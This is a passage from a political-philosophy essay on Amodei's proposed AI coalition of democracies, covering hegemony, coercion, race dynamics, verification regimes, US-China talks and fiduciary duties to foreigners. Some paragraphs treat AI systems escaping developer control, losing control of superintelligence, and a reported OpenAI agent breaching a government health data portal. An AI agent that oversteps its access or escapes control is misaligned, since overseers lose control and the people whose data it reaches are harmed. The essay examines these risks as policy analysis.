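The argument does not assume that democracies are cruel or make insincere promises. Its second premise comes from the coalition's own supporters, who expect a lead in AI to bring overwhelming power.

### Four tests

Trustees have power over other people too, so power alone does not make someone a hegemon. Four questions help to tell them apart:

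| Question | Trustee | Benevolent hegemon |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the common good? | The trustee, within terms that someone else has set | The hegemon, on its own terms |
| Who can contest the judgment? | The beneficiaries, or someone acting for them | Nobody whom the hegemon must obey |
| Who profits? | The beneficiaries, apart from any agreed fee | The hegemon, and others when their interests coincide |
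| Who can leave? | Beneficiaries, once they can manage for themselves | Nobody, because its power reaches those who reject it |

On the first test, the coalition resembles a hegemon. Its founders would write the standards and decide which governments met them and which were adversaries. They would judge what was good for everyone, though only their own citizens had authorised them.

The coalition only partly passes the second test. Members could object to one another's decisions, and their citizens could vote against them. Outsiders could protest or appeal to sympathetic voters, but Amodei's plan gives them no body that could make the coalition reconsider.

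The coalition would spread AI's economic gains among its members, whose companies would also face less competition. A trustee can also profit to some extent, as when the uncle who manages the children's money takes a fee, but he must put the beneficiaries first when their interests conflict with his. Such a conflict could arise if a clinic in Lagos relied on a cheap Chinese model, because restrictions on Chinese developers could raise the clinic's costs and increase an American company's sales. Kristol and Kagan largely avoided the problem by assuming that such conflicts were rare.

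The last test is whether a country can escape the coalition's power. Kagan was still defending hegemony in 2022. *Robert Kagan's Selective Memory* (2022), a hostile review from the Quincy Institute, says he described it as willing submission. But submission is willing only if people can refuse. A country could decline to join the AI coalition or leave it later, but the coalition would still have military superiority and control the best chips. In a family trust, by contrast, the grandchildren can take their money when they grow up and have nothing more to do with their uncle.

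As Amodei describes it, the coalition would fail all four tests in its treatment of outsiders. Members would do better, since they would help write the rules and share the gains. The results could change if the founders, for instance, let others set some of the coalition's terms or promised outsiders a fixed share of the profits.

### An offer or a threat?

Amodei wants to draw in the rest of the world by making it "less and less attractive to be outside" the coalition. Critics may see this as a threat, and supporters as an offer that improves over time. Whether it is a threat or an offer depends on what we compare it with.

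Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) contains the standard account of how threats differ from offers. Roughly, a threat would make you worse off if you refused, and an offer would make you better off if you accepted, compared with the normal and expected course of events. Nozick saw that "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. Suppose a slave owner beats a man every day, and one evening promises to skip the next day's beating if the man does an unpleasant job. This is an offer compared with what the man predicts, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating. Nozick suggested using the comparison the man himself would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat.

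Alan Wertheimer put more weight on rights in *Coercion* (1987). On his account, a proposal is coercive when refusing it would leave you worse off than you have a right to be, and you have no reasonable choice but to accept. A surgeon who charges a fair price for a life-saving operation leaves the patient no reasonable choice but to accept, but does not coerce him as long as the patient has no right to free treatment. A mugger does coerce his victim, because the victim has a right to keep both his money and his life.

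The coalition could make staying outside less attractive in several ways, some morally different from others. One is to succeed. If members cured more diseases and grew richer, outsiders would fall behind without losing anything they had. A Nigerian government that then accepted the terms of membership would count as accepting an offer under both Nozick's and Wertheimer's accounts.

A coalition can also stop selling chips to its rivals. Chinese companies could buy much better chips before the American export controls of October 2022, so the controls made them worse off than they had been. It is less clear that the controls left them worse off than they had a right to be, because a seller can usually refuse to sell, and nobody has a right to buy equipment for repressing people. Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons, and few people think that a country coerces its rivals by refusing to sell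 them such weapons.

But the coalition would do more than refuse to sell its own chips. Its members control almost the whole supply of the best chips and chipmaking equipment, and they would work together to stop adversaries from buying either from any of them. Nozick himself argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), his later defence of private property, that a person may not take over the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. Today's AI is less necessary than water, but the comparison will become closer if medicine, farming and national defence come to depend on advanced AI, as many of the coalition's supporters expect. Withholding it would then be harder to describe as an ordinary refusal to sell.

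The coalition could also punish countries for staying out. In the 2024 version of the plan, which *The Hopium Wars* quotes, adversaries would eventually accept the bargain partly so as "not [to] fight a superior foe". This is deterrence if the coalition would fight only in self-defence, and no state has a right to attack others unopposed. But if the coalition might also attack a peaceful government for refusing the bargain, it is plainly threatening that government. Similarly, if Kazakhstan joined China's AI organisation and the United States responded by cancelling a chip sale it had already approved, Kazakhs would lose something they had good reason to count on.

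As it stands, Amodei's sentence describes neither an offer nor a threat. Later in the essay he says the coalition should make the disadvantages of staying outside clear, but not which ones it may impose. His plan includes sharing benefits, which is an offer, and denying adversaries access to the supply chain, which becomes more coercive as AI becomes more necessary.

### The charge of self-interest

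Some critics think the argument for a democratic lead is mainly a way to make money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies have used the threat of China since 2017. In 2018, as senators considered new rules for Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and services to the military, called for more Pentagon spending on AI to counter China, and in the same period won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in an essay that the free world's survival depended on beating China to advanced AI, and soon after started an investment fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. The article accepts that some advocates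 are sincere. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic.

Yao Xu and Guo Borui, scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, make a more specific case against Amodei in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They argue that his June essay could reassure investors before Anthropic goes public and repair the company's relations with the Trump administration. They also argue that the mandatory safety tests he wants would burden small developers more than Anthropic, which already does much of this testing.

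These motives are plausible, but the evidence for them is mixed. Zuckerberg used China to argue against regulation, whereas Amodei asks for more of it, and critics cite both as signs of self-interest. If supporting rules and opposing them both count as evidence of greed, neither is strong evidence of it. Yao and Guo themselves show that Amodei's position can be expensive. Anthropic needs customers around the world, yet it supports a policy that divides the world into blocs. The American export-control order of 12 June 2026 covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company withdrew both affected models from every customer because it could not easily separate foreign users from American ones.

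A motive would not refute the argument. A plumber who tells you that your boiler is dangerous may want to sell you a new one, but the boiler may still be dangerous, so it makes sense to ask someone else to check it. His interest matters when nobody else can check, because then you have only his word. It may also explain what he leaves out. Yao and Guo suggest, for example, that Amodei limited his ban on fully autonomous weapons to the United States to please the administration.

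The test of who profits is therefore separate from the charge of self-interest. The person who designs a coalition could be selfless even if its members keep all the gains, or greedy even if they share them fairly.

### How supporters can reply

Amodei answers that the coalition would rest on cooperation between sovereign states. This is a real difference from the empires of Mill's day. A member could set its own taxes, run its own schools, elect whom it liked and refuse to take part in a war. The entry standards would limit how it used AI, but it would have agreed to them.

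But legal authority does not rule out domination. A tenant is in charge of her own home, but if her landlord can evict her whenever he likes, she will be careful not to annoy him. A member that depended on American chips and models would be in a similar position. The order of 12 June gave allies no vote on whether their citizens could keep using Anthropic's models. Outsiders would be worse off, because they would keep their sovereignty but have no share in the coalition's decisions. Sovereignty may even harm people in Tehran, since it protects the government that represses them. The reply shows that the coalition need not become an empire, but outsiders could still be subject to its power.

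Kagan's second reply is that France, China, Germany, Japan or Russia would use America's power worse. When people called the United States arrogant, he asked, "compared with whom?" He also rejected a balance between equals, because the great powers regularly fought one another in the eighteenth century, when he says the first Concert of Europe operated. If someone is going to dominate the world with advanced AI, a person in Lagos could reasonably prefer that it be a group of democracies.

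The historical evidence is weaker than Kagan suggests. The great powers went almost forty years without fighting one another after the Concert of Europe began, usually dated to 1815. But even if some other state would dominate if the democracies did not, the reply would show only that people should prefer the coalition to its rival, not that the coalition would leave them free. Someone who has to choose between two masters may have good reason to choose the kinder one, but he will still have a master. Necessity would also justify only as much power as the coalition needed to prevent something worse, and only for as long as the danger lasted, so it would not justify an "eternal 1991".

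The remaining reply is that domination comes in degrees, and a power subject to checks dominates people less than one that may do anything. Anthropic writes that governments that answer to their people face checks on how they use technology. Gaddis's observation that much weaker allies often got their way in the early Cold War gives this reply some historical support. *Getting Hegemony Right* attributes this kind of success to institutions. On this account, the United States built a "stakeholder" hegemony after the Second World War, and other countries accepted its greater power because it gave them a place in a stable, cooperative order.

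Critics can answer that benevolence without checks does not last. An article in The American Conservative argues that unchecked power creates its own motives, and notes that the founders of the United States divided power even among elected officials. Supporters accept this point and propose checks as the remedy. This is the best of the three replies because it is the only one that challenges the premise that outsiders would have no control over the coalition.

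The reply's success depends on who controls the checks. Suppose a master's wife often talks him out of punishing the people he has enslaved. They are safer with her in the house, but they depend on her kindness as well as his. A court they could go to themselves would reduce his power over them much more. Most of the checks that the coalition's supporters describe are like the wife's influence. Voters, judges and allied governments inside the bloc control them, and may or may not care about foreigners. The reply therefore does a good deal to answer the charge for members such as Japan, which could bargain with the United States and refuse to cooperate. It would answer the charge for people in Lagos or Chengdu only if they, or someone who had to act for them, could overrule the coalition.

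## The case for control shared with rival states

Some critics think the coalition would fail to protect people even if it kept every promise to outsiders. They believe nobody, inside or outside the coalition, can be safe from advanced AI unless China and other rivals help control it. One argument is that AI's worst dangers cross borders, so inspectors must be able to go wherever those dangers arise. Another is that a state that tries to win a decisive lead makes the dangers worse for everyone, including itself.

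### Dangers that cross borders

Ryan (2026) wrote *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* for the Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation. He accepts much of what Amodei writes about the dangers of AI but finds Amodei's international plan unconvincing. Ryan points out that a disease designed with AI's help, or an AI system that escaped its developers' control, would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. He concludes that managing such risks requires verification wherever the risks are, not only in countries that already trust one another. It also requires legitimacy, by which he means that those who must follow the rules had some part in writing them.

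Ryan doubts that a coalition could easily provide either. He adds that many developing countries are among the most exposed, because their hospitals can take few extra patients and their infrastructure has weak cyberdefences. Yet Amodei's essay mentions them only as possible recipients of benefits.

The danger can also come from inside the coalition. Australia, an American ally, said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Since the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, foreigners have at least as much reason to want American developers inspected as Chinese ones.

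But this argument supports shared inspection more than shared control. Villagers downstream of a chemical works in another country need to know what it stores and need some way to stop it from poisoning the river, but they do not need to own half of it. A coalition could in principle hold the most capable AI and still let Chinese and Nigerian inspectors into its data centres.

Ryan raises the main objection himself. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and a decade of negotiations collapsed. He concludes that governments should start designing inspections for AI early. An early start helps if the problem is a lack of time, but biological inspections are also hard because a vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory.

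AI is easier to inspect in one respect, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. But running a downloaded model takes far fewer chips, and inspectors would probably never know that someone was using it to design a virus. Verification could therefore do more to stop developers from building a dangerous new model than to stop people from misusing one already in circulation.

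### How a race could defeat its own purpose

The second argument is against the race itself. Tegmark opposed the entente strategy in 2024, and Katzke and Futerman set out a detailed case against racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. For the sake of argument, they grant supporters' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They then argue that a race would be extremely dangerous if those assumptions were true.

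Developing advanced AI without rival states could start a war. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have good reason to attack the project before Americans finished it. China might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, and gamble that the United States would not risk a nuclear war in response.

Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. China might not realise how much superintelligence mattered, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide its project, but China would probably notice the electricity use, construction and supply chains. Or China might expect to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could risk slowing down for safety. Spying creates a similar problem, because the United States loses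 its lead if China can steal its models, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

A race would also make it harder to keep control of a superintelligence that could defeat any army. If AI improved fast enough to give one side a decisive advantage, methods for controlling today's systems might soon stop working, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. Competition would also push developers to move people from safety research to making AI more capable.

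Even a controlled superintelligence could destroy the democracy that built it. The company, project leader or security officials in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman add that a project run quickly and in secret would leave the public no say in how the project's leaders used this power.

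The argument is conditional, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who expects AI to strengthen countries gradually. Katzke and Futerman accept this and note that the United States can seek a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. The American lead in computing power has not provoked a Chinese attack, perhaps because Chinese leaders do not expect AI to disarm them, or because they fear retaliation.

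But the argument creates a problem for Amodei and Anthropic, who expect a longer lead to give democracies time to make AI safe. A longer lead would also give China less hope of catching up, and so more reason to attack if it believed superintelligence was close.

### Can rivals trust each other?

Supporters of the coalition can reply that the race will happen anyway, because a state that holds back will simply lose to one that does not. Katzke and Futerman disagree. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs, shown here with the American payoff first:

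| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing, because winning the race would still expose it to war, loss of control and a coup. If China races, the United States does better by racing too. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine.

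The answer depends heavily on how good winning would be. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival's restraint. If it were worth more than 10, a state would do better to race whatever its rival did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race even though both would be better off if neither did. People who think democracies could win safely and use their victory well are therefore assuming a different game from the one Katzke and Futerman describe.

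Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government would race to build superintelligence despite a serious risk of killing everyone. Suppose the United States thinks that if it races, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of superintelligence and everyone will die. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading either to the same disaster or to Chinese dominance. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction will race, because 10% is less than 20%.

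A woman in Lagos might see the choice differently, because she could survive Chinese dominance but not human extinction. If Chinese developers were also 10% likely to lose control, American restraint would reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 2%. A decision that is rational for a state that puts its own survival first may be terrible for everyone else.

Inspections could also change the US government's calculation. If they reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to below 10%, the United States would do better to hold back. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That seems less clear in 2026, when companies develop frontier models alongside the products they sell and use those products to write much of their own code. An inspector might find the same data centre being used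 to serve customers and to improve AI at different times of day.

### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the most detailed of the three designs for shared control discussed here. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and believe that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Their draft agreement would postpone superintelligence until developers can make it safe, possibly for decades. They argue that the United States could not postpone it alone, because the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, a developer elsewhere might take their place within a couple of years.

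The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model. They could use up to 10^22 operations without permission, but would need approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. Larger training runs would be illegal. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its R1 model, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could keep using the existing ones.

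Anyone keeping computing power equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips in one place would have to put it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 400 trillion operations a second during training, sixteen would need about five years to reach the legal limit, while a thousand could reach it in a month. Small groups of chips are therefore much less dangerous, unless better methods let developers do more with less computing power.

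Inspectors would initially have continuous access to the monitored chips. Governments would trace existing chips, track new ones from the factory and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier. They would use interviews and whistleblowers to monitor researchers, since counting chips would not reveal new ideas. They could impose sanctions and visa bans on countries that refused to cooperate, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

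Scher and colleagues think the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it today, but that new methods could make it less effective. They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. The agreement would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also require the United States to give up its technological lead.

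A supporter of the coalition will see that last drawback as decisive. If China cheated successfully, the United States would have given up its best protection against cheating. Inspections would need to catch China early enough for others to respond, and nobody has tested whether they could. But the United States would still have many more chips than China, provided they stayed on American soil. If the agreement collapsed before China had made much secret progress, the United States could probably restart from a stronger position.

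### A United Nations process

Ryan proposes a broader arrangement, in which the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, would set up a process on frontier AI verification before the technology's next major leap. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in writing the standards for testing and reporting. Its designers would draw on past arms control to make inspections work even between governments that distrust one another. A body with authority beyond any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. The UN would work with regional organisations and independent assessors.

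Of the three designs, this one would give a country like Nigeria the most influence over frontier AI. Nigeria would help write the rules, whereas Amodei would let it apply to join a coalition whose founders had already written them. But a General Assembly vote cannot force the United States to let inspectors into its data centres. In November 2026 Trump declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If the United States refused to admit a UN body, that body could not inspect most of the world's AI computing power. Ryan does not explain how to overcome such a refusal.

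### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, announced plans for a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025. China presents it as open to any sovereign state, whatever its government's values. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the plan with 14 other international bodies and agreements on AI. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They found that Western-led arrangements, such as the G7's code for AI developers, often choose members for their shared values and focus on rights and safety. China's plan emphasises sovereignty and spreading AI to poorer countries.

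Guey and colleagues scored each body by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. China's organisation scored +2, the European Union's AI Act scored −2, and the UN's dialogue and scientific panel scored 0. An obvious drawback is that a body that strongly emphasises both development and rights can get the same score as one that emphasises neither. The researchers also acknowledge that they compared a founding statement from China with negotiated legal texts from elsewhere. Promising openness is much easier than agreeing on who pays and who decides, and China had settled neither question when they wrote in June 2026.

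The plan has still attracted interest. Kazakhstan joined as a founding member in July, and Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at its Shanghai AI conference that month. Practical help may matter more than a debate about superintelligence to a government with few chips and no models of its own.

But open membership does not give members shared control. A Kazakh official could attend meetings in Shanghai without gaining any say over how Chinese companies develop AI or how the Chinese government uses it. Admitting every government also means setting lower entry standards. Amodei's standards would at least require Kazakhstan's rulers to renounce AI-powered repression, while China's organisation would admit them without that condition.

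### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

The talks between the United States and China are the closest thing to shared control so far, but they are still far from it. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 that their governments would discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first dialogue took place shortly before Xi visited Washington in September.

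During that visit, the two governments established a continuing dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In their announcements, the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026) observed that the White House announcement did not give a starting date for the incident channel, define an incident or list what each side would disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other.

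Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control.

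After returning home, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would be or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that the agreement did not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement included the military understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

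At the start of December, the two governments had a dialogue, plans for an incident channel and some spoken commitments. The presidents were expected to meet again in Miami that month. Neither government had announced a limit on how capable an AI system either country could build. Katzke and Futerman regard even a public promise as a fairly weak way to build trust, since a state that breaks it loses little except credibility. An unwritten promise is weaker still, because each side can later claim that it meant something else.

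### People without a seat

If the American and Chinese governments eventually agreed on real limits on AI, people in Chengdu would have had those limits negotiated by a government they did not choose and could not remove. That government might still speak for them on some risks. It wants to prevent an American accident from killing them, but it has much less interest in protecting them from its own actions.

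An agreement could strengthen the government's hold over her. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict new models but let governments keep using existing ones, including for surveillance. It would also give officials more power to watch researchers and control computers. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarianism, though they think the present course creates more. Their plan might save her life without making her freer. The coalition's supporters are right to treat this as a serious drawback, but their own plan would not give her a vote either.

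The woman in Lagos would object instead that Nigeria had no seat on the draft's Executive Council, which would start with only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can change the rules quickly, and they expect to add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Nigeria has neither, but it would still face limits on its chips and possible sanctions if it refused to cooperate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty created a similar division between states with and without nuclear weapons.

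A two-power agreement could even leave weaker countries with less influence than they have now, because they could no longer bargain with one power by threatening to turn to the other. They would lose this leverage even if the agreement also made AI safer. Kazakhstan, for example, can still seek chips from Washington and a founding seat in Shanghai. If Washington and Beijing jointly decided who could use advanced AI, Kazakhstan could not turn to one after being refused by the other.

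## What impartial trusteeship would require toward the people of rival states

A person in Chengdu would have no vote in a coalition of democracies or in an agreement her own government negotiated with Washington. Supporters of impartial trusteeship ask what the holders of advanced AI would owe her in either case. They need not believe that democracies ought to lead, and they would accept a coalition as trustee only if it took on definite duties toward her that someone independent could enforce. They argue that a coalition that refused these duties could still defend its own citizens but could no longer claim to hold AI for everyone.

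Some lawyers have asked what governments owe to people they do not govern, and armies have had written duties toward enemy civilians for more than a century. Nobody designed these rules for AI, so we have to see which apply to it.

### States as trustees of humanity

The Israeli legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti thinks our idea of a sovereign state is out of date. *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2013) compares the old idea to owning a large estate, separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts. It compares a state today to a small flat in a crowded tower block, where two hundred families live, none can move out, and one family's overflowing bath wets the ceiling of the family below.

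Benvenisti's *AJIL Symposium* (2013), a summary of the article, gives three reasons governments owe something to foreigners. People cannot run their own lives if foreign governments make many of the decisions that shape those lives. Everyone has equal moral worth, so a government needs a reason for treating foreigners differently from citizens. And the earth belongs to everybody, so a state that keeps part of it for its own use should tell the people it shuts out why.

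He derives a deliberately small set of duties from these reasons. A government must consider foreigners' interests when it makes policy, give a voice to those it affects, and accommodate them when its own people lose nothing by it. In a catastrophe it may have to accept some loss. It owes these duties even to the people of states that do not reciprocate, although it may take that into account in its decisions.

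Suppose engineers in a coalition country discover a flaw in the software that runs Chengdu's waterworks. Under Benvenisti's duties, the coalition must warn the city if it can do so without sacrificing anything. If people in Chengdu asked for chips, and supplying them would reduce members' military lead, the coalition would have to consider the request and hear the arguments for it, but could then refuse.

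This falls well short of giving foreigners equal weight. A government could listen to foreigners' objections to a policy that would save ten of its own citizens and kill twenty foreigners, and still go ahead. Benvenisti allows this because governments are also trustees for their own people and may have good reasons to put them first. But a coalition that claims to hold AI for all humanity needs to do more. If the uncle who manages the grandchildren's money read the boy's letters, heard him out and then spent everything on the two girls, he would have considered the boy's interests without being impartial.

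Elected governments may find it hard to be impartial. Americans choose a president to look after Americans, and he cannot easily put them first and also count a life in Tehran equally, any more than one lawyer can act for both sides in a divorce. Supporters of trusteeship could propose moving some decisions about AI to a body with a different mandate. Voters already accept that judges must not favour their own side. But the governments would have to give up those decisions and not interfere when one went against them.

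Christopher McCrudden (2013), a lawyer who shares the theory's aims, objects in another *AJIL Symposium* post that Benvenisti never explains why people have equal moral worth, so we cannot tell what that equality requires. It might require only that states not violate foreigners' human rights, which is much less than considering foreigners in every decision. McCrudden sees no historical evidence that humanity once gave states territory on conditions. He also suspects paternalism. Haiti and the United States would owe these duties to each other, and when Benvenisti considers whether weak states might be worse off as a result, he asks whether traditional sovereignty is still good for them.

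McCrudden prefers simpler grounds, such as a state's own interests, its membership of a community or its promises. For example, he argues that Britain should obey the European Court of Human Rights because it at least implicitly promised to when it joined the system. A promise may also be enough for an AI coalition. If the coalition won support by saying that it would use AI for the good of all, outsiders could hold it to that promise without first proving why everyone counts equally. This argument would not apply to a coalition that promised only to protect its members, but such a coalition would no longer be claiming to hold AI on behalf of all humanity.

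The International Court of Justice used Benvenisti's phrase "trustees of humanity" when it discussed fairness between generations in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Benvenisti's *Trustees of Humanity* (2026) reads the opinion as support for his theory. However, advisory opinions do not bind states, and this one concerned greenhouse gases. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, on the research project that grew out of Benvenisti's work, finds that the law already imposes some duties toward outsiders. The examples in his 2013 summary are modest, such as letting foreigners pass through a strait, and would not oblige anyone to share a medicine.

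### Power used on behalf of everyone

Two other law professors, Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent, ask for more in their book *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). A fiduciary, such as a trustee or guardian, holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person. *The Internal Morality of International Law* (Fox-Decent and Criddle 2018) restates the book's central test, that public power is legitimate only if we can understand its use as action on behalf of everyone subject to it.

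For example, a government that makes tobacco companies print health warnings limits their freedom of expression, but it can publicly justify the rule as made for everyone, including the companies. A government that tortures a prisoner cannot say that it does so on the prisoner's behalf. So people may lose from a decision and still have no complaint, provided the government can justify it to them as made on behalf of everyone, including them. Fox-Decent and Criddle add that officials must resist corruption and capture, treat like cases alike and have due regard for people's legitimate interests.

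They combine this test with a ban on what they call unilateralism, which means dictating terms to someone of equal standing. Nobody may use another person merely as a means or hold arbitrary power over them, even without abusing it. Pettit objects to the kind master for the same reason. States that disagree should negotiate in good faith and, if necessary, go to an impartial arbitrator or court. A coalition that told China to accept its terms or go without advanced AI would struggle to meet this standard, even if the terms were good for people in China. Its supporters could reply that a seller who sets a condition is not dictating to anyone. That reply is more convincing if buyers can manage without the product.

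It is less clear whether the theory protects someone in Chengdu. According to William & Mary Law School's announcement of the book *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, states are trustees for their own nationals and for foreigners *subject to their jurisdiction*. A terrorism suspect in an American cell abroad is plainly subject to American power, but a teacher in Chengdu is not, in the ordinary legal sense, so the coalition could say that its duties don't extend to her.

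But Fox-Decent and Criddle also write that a fiduciary relationship arises when one party holds entrusted power over another's legal or practical interests. If advanced AI becomes as important as the coalition's supporters expect, controlling it would give the coalition enormous power over the teacher's practical interests. However, the theory also requires that this power be entrusted. On this theory, international law entrusts states with power over their territory, but no treaty entrusts anyone with advanced AI. The theory can therefore guide how a coalition treats outsiders without giving it any authority over them. Similarly, Fox-Decent and Criddle agree that a state that took its power by conquest may lack legitimacy even if it now governs well.

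Critics of Fox-Decent and Criddle's theory think it is too demanding for states that use force abroad. Kimberley Trapp and Edmund Robinson call it unrealistic to treat a state that fights an armed group in another country as if it were standing in for that country's government. Fox-Decent and Criddle answer that the United States has already put limits modelled on human rights into its rules for fighting insurgents and terrorists. They would require a state to show publicly that its force was the least harmful means available and harmed no more civilians than strictly necessary.

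### What an army owes an enemy population

Military occupation is the clearest case of a state with power over its enemy's people. *Fiduciary Principles in International Law* (Criddle, 2019) includes it among the areas of law that ideas of trusteeship have influenced. Governments argued over the rules of occupation at conferences in Brussels in 1874 and The Hague in 1899, where weak states wanted protection from strong ones. In the revised rules, the *Convention (IV) Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907), they declared that they wished to serve "the interests of humanity" even in war.

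Under Article 43 of the Hague Regulations, an occupier's basic duty is to do all it can to restore order and keep people safe, "while respecting, unless absolutely prevented, the laws in force in the country" (translation reproduced in Dinstein, 2011, *The maintenance of law and order in occupied territories*). Sassòli (2004), in *Article 43 of the Hague Regulations and Peace Operations*, reads this as covering civil life and public welfare as well as policing. The occupier need not succeed, but it must try, using every proportionate means that the law allows.

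The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 added more definite duties. An occupier must ensure that civilians have enough food and medicine, and the 1977 protocol extends this to clothing, bedding and shelter, as the reference entry *Occupied territory* explains. The occupier must also let the Red Cross and other impartial organisations bring relief. HaMoked's *(Hague) Regulations Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907) summarises the rule on property, Article 55, as a responsibility for the welfare of the occupied country's public buildings, land and other assets. For example, the occupier may use a state forest and sell some of the timber, but it may not cut down the whole forest and take the proceeds home.

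An occupying army's duties to civilians do not depend on how their government has behaved. The army must see that people in a city it occupies have food, even if their government started the war. A person in Chengdu would want a coalition that holds advanced AI to adopt the same principle.

Occupation law also generally forbids an occupier to remake a country's laws and institutions, even for the people's supposed good and even when it controls the whole territory. This limit has not always held, and Arai-Takahashi (2012), in *Preoccupied with occupation*, describes how many occupiers and scholars have tried to justify exceptions to it. A coalition that wanted to change how a rival government ruled would face the same temptation, with the added excuse that some of that government's laws are cruel.

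The analogy to military occupation fails because a coalition with a lead in AI would not control its rivals' territory. An army counts as an occupier only where it actually has authority, and it has to supply the hospitals there because it has usually displaced the officials who did. In Chengdu, the Chinese government would still run the hospitals, so the coalition would not take on an occupier's duty to keep order or provide for the city. It would also lack an occupier's reason to leave, since the law treats occupation as temporary, while a lead in AI has no natural end.

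Article 23 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which covers relief for civilians, including those living under their own government, comes closer. A state at war must let medical supplies through to its enemy's civilians, though it does not have to send any itself. It may refuse if it has serious reason to fear that the enemy will divert the supplies or gain a definite military or economic advantage from them. A coalition at peace with China could hardly owe people there less than this. Even in war, Article 23 might forbid the coalition from threatening to punish an Indian company for selling them a medicine that AI had helped to design.

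### Six duties

From the ordinary idea of a trust, the theories of the state and the law of occupation, we can derive six duties that a coalition would owe to rival populations:

1. Do no avoidable harm.
2. Weigh rival lives equally.
3. Take no private profit.
4. Give reasons and a hearing.
5. Account to someone independent.
6. Hand over power when the ground for holding it ends.

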